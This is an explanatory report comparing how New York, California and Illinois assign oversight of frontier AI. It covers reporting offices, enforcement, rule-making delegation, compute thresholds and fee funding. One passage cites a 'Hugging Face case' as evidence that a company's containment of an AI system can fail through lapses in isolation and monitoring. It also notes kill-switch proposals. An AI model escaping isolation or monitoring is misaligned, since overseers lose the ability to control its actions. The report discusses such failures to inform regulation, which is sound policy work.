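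The exemption from the state's public records law covers these summaries as well as the incident reports, and it still applies when DIGIT passes a report to another agency. Within DIGIT, only authorised staff may see the documents about internal use. From January 1, 2028, DIGIT must send an annual report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in both houses and the senior members of two legislative committees. The report must contain anonymised and combined information about incidents and any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends. WRFA calls the report public. Before 2028, legislators will receive regular accounts of DIGIT's work only if they ask for them.

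### DIGIT's rules

DIGIT may adopt regulations to implement the act and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more, such as what they learned after an incident. Companies currently only have to post their frameworks on their websites, but the act lists sending them to DIGIT as a possible additional requirement. The next section discusses how far a court would let these powers extend.

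New York's act gives DIGIT broad power over reporting but no express power to change the compute or revenue threshold. DIGIT can recommend changes in its annual report, and elected legislators then decide whether to make them.

DIGIT may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of New York's if the federal rule is at least as strict. This reduces duplicate paperwork because the company reports to federal authorities and sends DIGIT a copy at the same time. If the federal rule is later weakened below New York's standard, DIGIT must withdraw its acceptance.

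### The attorney general's AI unit

Most enforcement belongs to New York's elected attorney general, although the sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes DIGIT as an office that will "enforce the law". Apart from the daily fines for registration failures, DIGIT must rely on the attorney general to sue. The attorney general can sue when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. A judge, not DIGIT, would decide the penalty. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

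Attorney General Letitia James's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will bring these cases. James chose Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and AI-generated intimate images. In addition, it will draft policy proposals and advise other investigators. James was still hiring the unit's staff when she announced it in November.

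The two offices depend on each other. Incident reports go to DIGIT, which need only "consider" sending them to the attorney general. If DIGIT kept a report to itself, James's lawyers might not know they had a case. Separating the offices may encourage companies to confide in DIGIT, but the act does not guarantee that a company's report will never be used against it. The incentive is therefore weaker than in a system that offers protection from penalties.

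The attorney general has other sources of information. The RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, but a few days before Gilman's appointment, James's office publicised an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous or possibly illegal AI development, as Spangler noted.

### Plans for a stronger New York office

At the September 21 news conference, before the law had taken effect, Hochul said the state could look into an AI "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous system, as a further safeguard. The suggestion followed California's lead, according to Edwards (2026) in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*. Newsom had made a similar proposal, and in the summer a Democrat and a Republican in Congress had proposed a bill requiring developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems.

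Newsom's interest is a notable change, because he vetoed SB 1047 when it contained a shutdown requirement. According to Future of Privacy Forum, critics had called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53 left it out. Hochul did not commit the state to a requirement, and difficult questions remain open, such as who could order a shutdown and on what evidence. On November 24 she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

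Legislators have gone further. At the end of October, state senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- DIGIT could limit the computing power that developers use for training and for automated AI research, where this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
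- Independent examiners with a state licence would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments.
- Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.
- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including the deployment of a model in New York.

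The bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. The spending test is meant to catch rich companies that the present $500 million revenue test would miss because they have not yet released a product and so may have little revenue.

The first provision would transform DIGIT, which mostly collects information under the present RAISE Act. An office that could limit computing power would make decisions worth enormous sums to the companies concerned, based on evidence that outsiders might be unable to see. The case for a board with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would then be much stronger than it is for an office that mainly reads reports.

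Supporters cite the Hugging Face case. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating it had received limited access to company information and only a few days to work. He said examiners needed enough technical background to stop companies "being able to run circles around them". The incident is good evidence that a company's own containment can fail and that voluntary access may be too limited. It is weaker evidence for limits on computing power, since the immediate failure was in isolation and monitoring. Snyder supports those limits more generally because he thinks companies are speeding up development, partly by automating research, faster than they can make it safe.

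Another New York bill, the TERMINATOR Act, would also build on the RAISE Act, according to Clark. Both bills are only proposals, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state AI laws. It would also authorise $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Spangler reports that a White House official told Newsday that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

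### California's SB 53

In California, by contrast, Wiener's second bill gives the work to three existing bodies. It creates no new regulator and no board with power over rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

**The Office of Emergency Services** is California's disaster agency. It receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. In New York, a developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule. The emergency office must review the incident reports, but the bill lets it adopt regulations only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules.

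**The Department of Technology** has a purely advisory role. Each year it reviews the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, and recommends any changes to the legislature.

The attorney general receives reports from employees who believe their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, and sues violators for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general is also elected in California.

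An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology, a change that MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) highlighted. Given New York's decision as well, neither state has delegated the power to change the compute threshold. In 2024 the Assembly committee had considered that power important enough to assign it to a board. Both states will need a new statute if 10^26 operations turns out to be the wrong figure.

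The Assembly committee's analysis lists other concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, reduced the $10 million maximum penalty, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments. Anthropic backed SB 53, and the Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0.

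Spreading the work this way avoids a new bureaucracy, but no single body sees all the evidence. Incident reports go to an office whose main expertise is emergencies, whistleblowers' reports go to prosecutors, and the officials who advise on the law's scope may see neither. SB 53 allows the emergency office and the attorney general to pass reports on, so the problem is manageable if they do. In New York, DIGIT both receives the incident reports and recommends changes to the law.

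The public has had little basis for judging the arrangement in the law's first year. SB 53 does not require annual reports from the emergency office and the attorney general until January 1, 2027, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by the same date. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system of independent safety audits and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers, according to StateScoop. SB 1047, which he vetoed, had also required audits.

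SB 53 did create one appointed body, a 14-member consortium that will plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, once the legislature provides money. The secretary of the Government Operations Agency appoints eight members, four from research institutions and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The consortium must include workers' and public interest representatives, who had no reserved seats on the Board of Frontier Models. The consortium will not regulate companies, so its work cannot show how a board with that power would use it.

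### Illinois and other states

Illinois has adopted the audit requirement that California dropped. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

The delay gives auditors time to develop methods and the state time to learn from the first frameworks that companies publish. It also means that no state law will require a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit until more than three years after Newsom's veto.

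Legislators in other states, including Michigan, have introduced their own frontier AI proposals, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A November 2026 report by an association of state chief information officers, summarised by StateScoop, found that at least 46 states had someone in charge of AI initiatives. These officials mostly oversee the government's own use of AI, not the companies that develop it. Even for this work, 75% of those who responded called insufficient staffing a major challenge, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. A state that wanted its own version of DIGIT would recruit from a small pool of experts.

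### Who does what in California and New York

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| **Receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | DIGIT, within 72 hours |
| **Receives summaries of internal risks** | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| **Receives whistleblowers' reports** | Attorney general | Attorney general, through a portal outside the act |
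| **Writes rules** | Office of Emergency Services, only to recognise federal reporting rules | DIGIT, to implement the act and possibly to add reporting duties |
| **Changes the compute threshold** | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Legislature, advised by DIGIT |
| **Enforces** | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million and then $3 million; DIGIT, $1,000 a day for registration failures |
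| **Pays** | The state; no fee on developers | Large frontier developers, in pro rata shares |

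## The power to set rules

A legislature delegates when it gives an agency the power to fill in or change legal rules. An official who can decide which companies the law covers has far more power over companies than one who can only suggest amendments. Neither California nor New York lets officials change the compute threshold, but both let them settle smaller questions.

### Four grades of delegation

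The weakest grant of power lets an agency recommend changes in the law to the legislature. Companies' duties stay the same until its elected members pass a new statute. California's Department of Technology has this role under SB 53, and DIGIT has a similar one under New York's *A. 9449*, the Assembly bill that contains the amended RAISE Act.

An agency that issues guidance has more influence, though how much depends on what the statute requires companies to do with it. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to implement the Frontier Model Division's guidance, but from June the bill would have required them only to consider it. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance every year, which could include "more specific components of, or requirements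 under," developers' duties. A developer that considered the guidance and rejected it would have broken no rule, but the attorney general could have cited the guidance as evidence of what a careful company does.

A stronger grant lets officials fill in technical details through binding regulations. The Government Operations Agency would have written such regulations for auditors. DIGIT can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, whose definitions leave some questions open. According to New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the count of training operations includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The definition does not mention the computing that another model uses to write training data. DIGIT could probably settle that point by regulation, and its answer could decide whether a company near the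 threshold falls under the law, but it could not lower the threshold itself from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

The strongest rule-setting power lets officials change who is regulated. SB 1047's June 2024 text would have given this power to the Division, and its August text would have given it to the Government Operations Agency. The bill was following a recent federal example. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, compared the agency's power to the US Commerce Department's discretion to adjust the threshold in President Biden's executive order.

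| | Recommends changes to the law | Issues guidance | Fills in details by regulation | Changes who is regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Division (June 2024)** | Only on incentives for open-source developers, through a committee | Yes | Standards for accrediting auditors | Yes, through compute thresholds |
| **Government Operations Agency (August 2024)** | No stated role | Yes, with the board's approval | Audit rules, with the board's approval | Yes, through compute thresholds, with the board's approval |
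| **Department of Technology (SB 53)** | Yes | No stated role | No | No |
| **DIGIT (RAISE Act)** | Yes | No stated role | Yes | No express power |

### Why SB 53 dropped the attorney general's power

The attorney general's power in the early version of SB 53 belonged to the strongest grade. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill 10–0 before legislators removed the power. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, they removed it as part of narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns". The analysis does not identify those concerns or indicate whether the committee agreed with them.

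A reasonable objection to this arrangement was that the attorney general also enforces SB 53, and so could redefine "developer" to include a company and then sue it. Legislators could have met that objection by giving the power to an agency that does not bring lawsuits, as SB 1047 had done. They kept it for themselves, which suggests that opponents disliked delegating the power, as well as giving it to the attorney general.

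The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Department of Technology's recommendations still make the definitions adaptable. But the definitions change only if legislators act, and usually after a delay. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 in response to the first recommendations would not take effect until January 1, 2028. An urgent bill can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house agree.

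### What the Division could have done with its thresholds

The limits on a power can matter more than its label, as a calculation with the June 2024 text shows. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $139 million. Smaller runs cost proportionately less:

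| Training operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million |
| 3 × 10^25 | 21 million | $42 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.4 million |

The bill covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. If the Division had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a $14 million model of that size would still have been outside the bill, because only legislators could change the cost threshold. At these prices $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold could have added only models between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

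Cheaper computing would have eliminated even that range. If the price of using a chip had fallen below $1.44 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it. The $100 million threshold would also have risen with inflation each year from 2026. The Assembly committee recognised that legislators might have to revise it if models of that size became both cheap and dangerous.

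The Division had more freedom to loosen the law than to tighten it. No provision capped the compute threshold, so if the evidence supported the change, the Division could have raised it to 10^27 operations and released companies from their duties. The committee expected that this might be necessary. It wrote that in five years, testing models trained with 10^26 operations might make no sense when others were a thousand times larger, and that the Division could be overwhelmed.

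The June text set no separate cost threshold for fine-tuned models. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with enough computing power became a developer with a full set of duties. Reaching the initial threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million. If the Division had lowered it to 10^24, a company spending $1.4 million could have come under the bill, and many start-ups can afford that.

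Scientific evidence might even have pushed the Division in that direction. The committee's own figures implied that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost about $2. A change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a dangerous new ability, and the bill required the Division to target models posing the "greatest risk" of enabling critical harm. But that phrase gave small companies much less certain protection than a figure in the statute.

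The August amendments set the missing figure at $10 million. A company that spent less than that on fine-tuning would not become a developer, and Calvin stressed that no government agency could change this. At the prices above, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so a fine-tuning run of 10^24 operations would have stayed outside the bill whatever the Government Operations Agency decided. Calvin also explained that a company would become responsible only if it did the full amount of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning that someone else had done on an open-source model before releasing it would not count.

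The amendment closed that gap but apparently opened another. SB 1047 also made developers responsible for some modified copies of their models, called "covered model derivatives". In AGORA's copy of the text, a fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters probably did not intend this. The original developer would still have had to assess the risk of such modifications when testing its own model.

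The August text also replaced "greatest risk" with "significant risk" in the instructions for updating the thresholds, which gave the agency somewhat more room to argue for a low number. The two cost thresholds still prevented the agency from regulating small companies.

### Whether the rules could change overnight

In July 2024 Daniel Jeffries, the head of the start-up Kentaurus AI, warned that "rules can change overnight" and that officials could move the threshold up or down (quoted in Goldman 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). The bill did allow the threshold to move in either direction, but it kept the original figures in force until at least 2027, and after that until the Division adopted new ones. It also required the Division to make any change by regulation, which in California means following the state's Administrative Procedure Act. SB 1047 exempted neither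 the Division nor its successor from that act.

The ordinary procedure has five main steps:

1. The agency publishes the proposed regulation, its reasons and an estimate of the economic effects. If it expects effects above $50 million in a year, it must first send a fuller economic assessment to the state's Department of Finance.
2. The public has at least 45 days to comment, and anyone may request a hearing.
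3. If the agency makes substantial changes related to the original proposal, it allows at least 15 more days for comment. It must respond to the objections and recommendations it receives.
4. The Office of Administrative Law, a separate state office, has 30 working days to review the result. It checks whether the statute authorises the regulation, whether the agency has shown that it is necessary and whether the people affected can easily understand it.
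5. An approved regulation normally takes effect on the first day of a calendar quarter.

Even a hurried agency would need about three months to finish a regulation, and the act generally allows up to a year from the first notice. The August version of SB 1047 also required the Board of Frontier Models to approve each regulation. Companies would have had months of warning before each change, though they might reasonably have complained that the rules were always under revision, since the bill called for new thresholds every year.

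Emergency regulations are much quicker. An agency usually must give only five working days' notice before submitting one, and the Office of Administrative Law then has ten calendar days to decide. A threshold could therefore change in less than three weeks. The agency must describe specific facts showing that immediate action is needed to avoid serious harm to the public, and convenience or speculation is not enough. If it knew about the problem early enough to use the ordinary procedure, it must explain why it did not. An emergency regulation lasts 180 days, and the agency can usually renew it only twice, for 90 days each time, while it completes the ordinary procedure.

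A company can also ask a court to declare a regulation invalid. It might argue that the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required step or lacked substantial evidence that the rule was necessary. If the agency issued an emergency regulation, the company can dispute whether the facts amounted to an emergency. This is a useful check on careless officials, but it is limited because judges tend to defer to an agency on technical questions, such as where to set a compute threshold, and a regulation usually remains in force while the case continues.

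Jeffries's warning applies better to guidance, which an agency can often revise without these steps. The clearest danger was the "covered guidance" that the March version made compulsory. California law prohibits agencies from enforcing "underground regulations", which are general rules they have not adopted through the proper procedure. A developer would have had a good case that the compulsory guidance was an underground regulation, but it would have needed to bring a challenge, possibly after spending money on compliance. The June amendments removed this problem by making the guidance optional.

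In New York, an agency such as DIGIT must normally publish a proposed rule and accept comments for 60 days. It can adopt an emergency rule without that wait, but the rule can initially last no more than 90 days.

### How far state courts let legislators delegate

The federal constitution's limits on delegation apply to Congress. State courts apply their own limits, and those in California are permissive. The leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), concerned a proposed ordinance that would have required the city of Alhambra to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Opponents said this would hand Alhambra's power over wages to officials in Los Angeles.

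The California Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a legislative body must decide the fundamental policy but may let others carry it out if there are adequate safeguards against abuse. Alhambra's voters would have made the basic decision to keep pay level with Los Angeles. The court considered it a practical safeguard that Los Angeles was no more willing than Alhambra to overpay its firefighters.

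The power to update SB 1047's thresholds would very probably have passed this test. Legislators had decided to regulate expensive models that might enable mass casualties or comparable damage. They told officials what evidence to consider, including the computing power behind models already identified as dangerous, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. The rule-making procedure and the courts were further safeguards. The June provision on fine-tuning was more vulnerable, because it let officials decide whether the bill would cover small companies at all. Even so, California courts rarely strike down a delegation.

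The March version's requirement to follow industry best practice would have let developers' duties change whenever their competitors adopted better precautions. A court might have reasoned, as in *Kugler*, that companies have little desire to impose needless costs on themselves. The vagueness of "best practice" would have been a more serious problem than the delegation.

New York's courts look more closely at what an agency does with a broad grant. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a ban on smoking in many indoor public places. The Public Health Council, an appointed body, had adopted the ban under a statute that let it deal with matters affecting public health. The court accepted that the legislature could grant such a power, but held that the council had used it to make policy that belonged to legislators. Four circumstances together persuaded the court:

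- The council had weighed health against economic and social interests, and created exemptions, for example for bars, that had no basis in public health.
- It had written a complete set of rules without legislative guidance, instead of filling in the details of an existing policy.
- Legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the same subject.
- The rules had not required special expertise in health.

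The court applied the same approach in 2014 when it struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. But in *Garcia v. New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene* (2018), it upheld a flu vaccination requirement for young children in day care, because legislators had given the city's health officials specific authority over vaccination.

DIGIT's powers are narrower than the Public Health Council's but loosely worded. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the grant of power to the Department of Financial Services as broad and expects that the department may seek a leading role in AI, as it has in cybersecurity. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) authorises rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and says that the office "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A company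 could argue that this wording lets the office consider such requirements but not impose them. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would leave the sentence with almost no purpose.

Rules requiring post-incident reports or copies of safety frameworks should survive a challenge, because the clause lists both as examples. A minimum safety standard for those frameworks would be much harder to defend, because legislators wrote a law about disclosure and removed the original ban on releasing dangerous models. If DIGIT restored that ban by regulation, a company could argue that officials were reviving a policy that elected legislators had dropped. It could make the same argument if legislators rejected the limits on computing power in the RAISE Act 2.0 bill and DIGIT then adopted them.

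DIGIT could also try to extend its power in a less obvious way, by using the registration form to demand test results or details of a company's security. The form must contain "all the information required by the office", according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), and a large developer cannot lawfully operate a frontier model without a current filing. But the statute goes on to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a court might limit DIGIT to similar information. An additional reporting rule would be more likely to survive a court challenge, and companies could comment on it first.

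### Vague standards and outdated numbers

Jeffries also complained that SB 1047's standards were "frustratingly vague". The California Chamber of Commerce had made the same objection in April 2024, citing the requirement that developers report any "AI safety incident". Such incidents included a model engaging in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. The bill did not define "unsafe", so developers would have had to guess which episodes to report.

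Legislators fixed that example in June by removing the word "unsafe" and requiring a report only when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, a term the bill defined. This made the duty more precise, though companies could still disagree about what "demonstrably" meant. The bill kept other broad phrases, such as "unreasonable risk" and harms of "comparable severity" to those on its list.

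Vague language costs companies money even if nobody sues them, because they may hire lawyers, take precautions the law does not require, or delay a useful product. The burden is heavier when the penalty is a percentage of a training cost above $100 million. But a broad standard can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, and a company cannot satisfy it by completing a checklist while ignoring an obvious problem.

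Courts also have long experience with some broad standards. In August legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care", which Calvin pointed out is the most common standard in injury liability law. The final bill required judges to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated risks. Those factors would have helped, but reasonable care for a doctor rests on many earlier cases and an established profession, and frontier AI doesn't have either yet.

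Critics who complain that a law is vague cannot easily oppose all delegation, because someone has to decide what a broad phrase requires. If legislators cannot specify it and an agency is not allowed to, companies will learn the answer from a judge after an accident. With a regulation, they can learn it beforehand, and in California the Office of Administrative Law can reject a regulation that is unclear. Critics who want precise duties therefore have a reason to support a limited power to fill in details, even if they oppose letting officials decide whom the law covers.

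A fixed number avoids this uncertainty but can go out of date, and developments in 2025 weakened the link between training compute and capability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, that cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model's published size and amount of training data imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the state threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

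The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable on most tests. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI's greater use of reinforcement learning and similar methods after the initial training, which at the time improved a model more cheaply than making the initial run larger.

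Training compute can still be useful as a first filter despite these cases. The companies with the most computing power still produce many of the most capable models, and Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, a leading model when it appeared in February 2025, took more than 10^26 operations to train. California and New York have also adapted the measure to include reinforcement learning and other later training, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions.

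Problems with New York's revenue threshold appeared even sooner. The sponsors of RAISE Act 2.0 proposed their spending test before the original act had taken effect. Legislators noticed the problem quickly, which is a point in favour of leaving the definitions to them. But until they pass the bill, a developer that spends billions and has little revenue will remain outside the strictest duties.

The power that SB 1047 would have delegated could not have solved the problem that DeepSeek illustrates. The $100 million cost threshold would have excluded V3 whatever compute threshold the Division chose. Without the cost threshold, a compute threshold low enough to include V3 would also have covered many less capable models. To keep such a law up to date, officials might need the power to add a different test, such as performance on dangerous tasks. Neither version of SB 1047 delegated that much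 power. Legislators who wanted to delegate it could reduce the legal risk by naming the permitted tests in the statute and keeping a minimum company size that officials could not change.

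## The power to charge fees

SB 1047 would have let the Frontier Model Division charge fees to the companies it oversaw, and New York will charge large developers once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Critics call such bodies "industry-funded", a phrase that covers who pays, who sets the amount and who permits the spending. These are separate decisions, so a company can pay for a regulator without any say over its budget.

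| | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who permits the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Division (July 2024)** | Developers filing certifications, and possibly others | The Division, up to its reasonable costs | Legislature |
| **SB 53** | Taxpayers | Legislature | Legislature |
| **DIGIT** | Large frontier developers | Department of Financial Services, to recover the full cost | Legislature |
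| **US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug reviews** | Drug companies and taxpayers | Congress, after the FDA negotiates with the industry | Congress |
| **Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator** | Banks | The regulator | The regulator |

### How the Division's fees would have worked

The July 2024 text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (LegiScan, 2024) required the Division to charge fees, including one for submitting a certification. The fees had to cover, but not exceed, the reasonable costs of running the Division and its board.

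The fees would have gone into the Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, a dedicated account inside California's General Fund, which holds most of the state's tax revenue. The Division could not have spent them until legislators appropriated them. The California Legislature's digest of February 2024 shows that Wiener's first draft already contained the fees, the fund and the appropriation rule.

The bill did not specify how to divide the cost among companies, or whether the Division could also charge the operators of large computing clusters. The fees could not have paid for the attorney general's lawsuits or for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, because the bill dealt with both in other sections. So taxpayers would have paid for enforcement even if developers had paid for everything the Division did.

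Taxpayers would probably have paid to start the Division too. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, said that no publicly known model was yet large enough to be covered. The Division would have needed staff before the first developer owed a fee.

### What the office would have cost

The Senate Appropriations Committee published the first cost estimate in May 2024. The Department of Technology expected one-time costs above $7 million and continuing costs above $9 million a year, according to the committee analyses collected by CalMatters. The department wanted 24 permanent and two temporary positions. These figures combined the Division with CalCompute, so they don't show what the Division alone would have cost.

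In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee listed the costs of the Division and CalCompute separately. The Government Operations Agency, which by then was to house the Division, expected to spend between $5 million and $10 million a year on the Division and its board. CalCompute would have cost another $7.4 million a year after its first year. The total, between $12.4 million and $17.4 million a year, is at least a third more than the $9 million figure from May. The increase is hard to interpret because a different agency made part of the estimate and legislators had added the board and the power to change thresholds.

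Salaries were the main uncertainty. The Department of Technology told the committee that private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times as much as the state did, and could add bonuses and shares. The department planned to rely on outside consultants for CalCompute, and the committee expected the Government Operations Agency to have similar trouble hiring specialists. With a budget at the lower end of the range, the office might have had too little expertise to question what developers told it.

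The committee listed the Division's whole cost under the General Fund without subtracting any fee income. It also noted that the state faced deficits of tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. Legislators reading the analysis could therefore have thought the Division would cost taxpayers up to $10 million a year, even though the bill required the Division to recover its reasonable costs from companies.

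The August amendments removed the fees along with the Division, but some of the work remained. In its revised estimate, the committee said the Government Operations Agency would bear an "unknown but potentially significant" cost for the board and the regulations, again from the General Fund. Taxpayers, rather than developers, would therefore pay for the remaining work.

SB 53 also relies on taxpayers. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for the July 2025 version of the bill, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

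A stronger regulator would cost much more. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on its finances, examined a proposed ballot initiative for a seven-member AI safety commission that could investigate companies and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in their systems' capabilities. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would pay registration fees and an annual assessment of up to 0.5% of their California revenue, or in some cases an assessment based on their research spending in the state. At the maximum rate, a company with $10 billion in California revenue would owe $50 million, possibly enough to run the commission. The state could also lend the commission up to $10 million, with interest, to address the start-up problem that SB 1047 left open.

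Under the same initiative, civil penalties would go into the commission's own fund, and the commission could fine a company up to 20% of its California revenue for some violations. Officials with a tight budget would then have a financial reason to impose fines, which is a different danger from capture. SB 1047, by contrast, put only fees into the Division's fund.

### New York's charges on banks, insurers and AI developers

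Long before New York's Department of Financial Services acquired DIGIT, state law made the banks and insurers the department supervises pay its operating expenses. Insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, while banks' charges depend on both their size and the work of supervising them. The RAISE Act extends the practice to large frontier developers, which will share the full cost of DIGIT's work.

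The department thus has experience in calculating and collecting such charges, but AI developers are a much smaller group than insurers. When hundreds of insurers share the cost of regulation, the regulator's budget depends little on any one of them. Only a handful of companies may share DIGIT's costs, so its budget could depend more heavily on each.

Legislators still control the department despite these charges, because New York's constitution prohibits the state from spending money without an appropriation. They could cut DIGIT's budget, and the developers' charges would then fall with its costs.

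### The line between a fee and a tax

In California, the legislature can create a regulatory fee by a simple majority, but a tax increase needs two-thirds of each house. In *Sinclair Paint Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1997), the California Supreme Court accepted as a regulatory fee a charge on companies whose products had contributed to lead contamination, although the money paid for services to children at risk of lead poisoning. Voters narrowed the definition of a fee in 2010 by passing Proposition 26, which the California Chamber of Commerce had campaigned for.

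Proposition 26 treats every charge imposed by the state as a tax unless it fits a listed exception. One exception covers the reasonable cost of issuing licences, carrying out investigations, inspections and audits, and enforcing the rules administratively. If a company challenges a charge, the state must prove three things:

- The charge fits an exception.
- The total is no more than necessary to cover the reasonable cost of the activity.
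- Each payer's share bears a fair or reasonable relationship to the burden it creates or the benefit it receives.

SB 1047's cap on fees was plainly meant to satisfy the second condition. The first would have been harder to meet. The Division would have reviewed certifications, which looks like investigation, but it would also have drafted jury instructions and advised the governor on emergencies, and it would not have issued licences. The state could have argued that these duties formed one regulatory programme, but a company could have replied that its fees were funding general government advice, which taxpayers should finance.

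The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyer, labelled the July version of SB 1047 as needing only a majority. If its fees had legally been a tax, the bill would have needed two-thirds, which is 54 of the Assembly's 80 members. The final Assembly vote was 48 to 16, six votes short of that, but the version it passed no longer contained fees, so a majority was enough. If legislators had kept the fees and a court had found them to be a tax, the Division would probably have survived without its dedicated income, because the bill's severability clause preserved the remaining provisions.

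New York does not require a two-thirds vote to raise taxes, but its courts expect a regulatory fee to be reasonably related to the cost of regulation. A charge limited to DIGIT's actual costs should meet that condition.

### Dividing a $5 million bill

Suppose an office costs $5 million a year and eight developers share the bill equally. Each would pay $625,000, which is 0.125% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million.

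Now suppose that the office divides the cost by revenue, and the eight companies have a combined revenue of $80 billion:

| Annual revenue | Number of companies | Each pays, equal shares | Each pays, by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 1 | $625,000 | $3,750,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 | $625,000 | $625,000 |
| $5 billion | 1 | $625,000 | $312,500 |
| $2 billion | 1 | $625,000 | $125,000 |
| $1 billion | 2 | $625,000 | $62,500 |
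| $500 million | 2 | $625,000 | $31,250 |

Dividing the budget among companies in proportion to revenue is easier on the smaller ones, but the largest now provides 75% of it. The concentration could be even greater if the formula counted all of a technology conglomerate's revenue, including its sales of advertising or phones.

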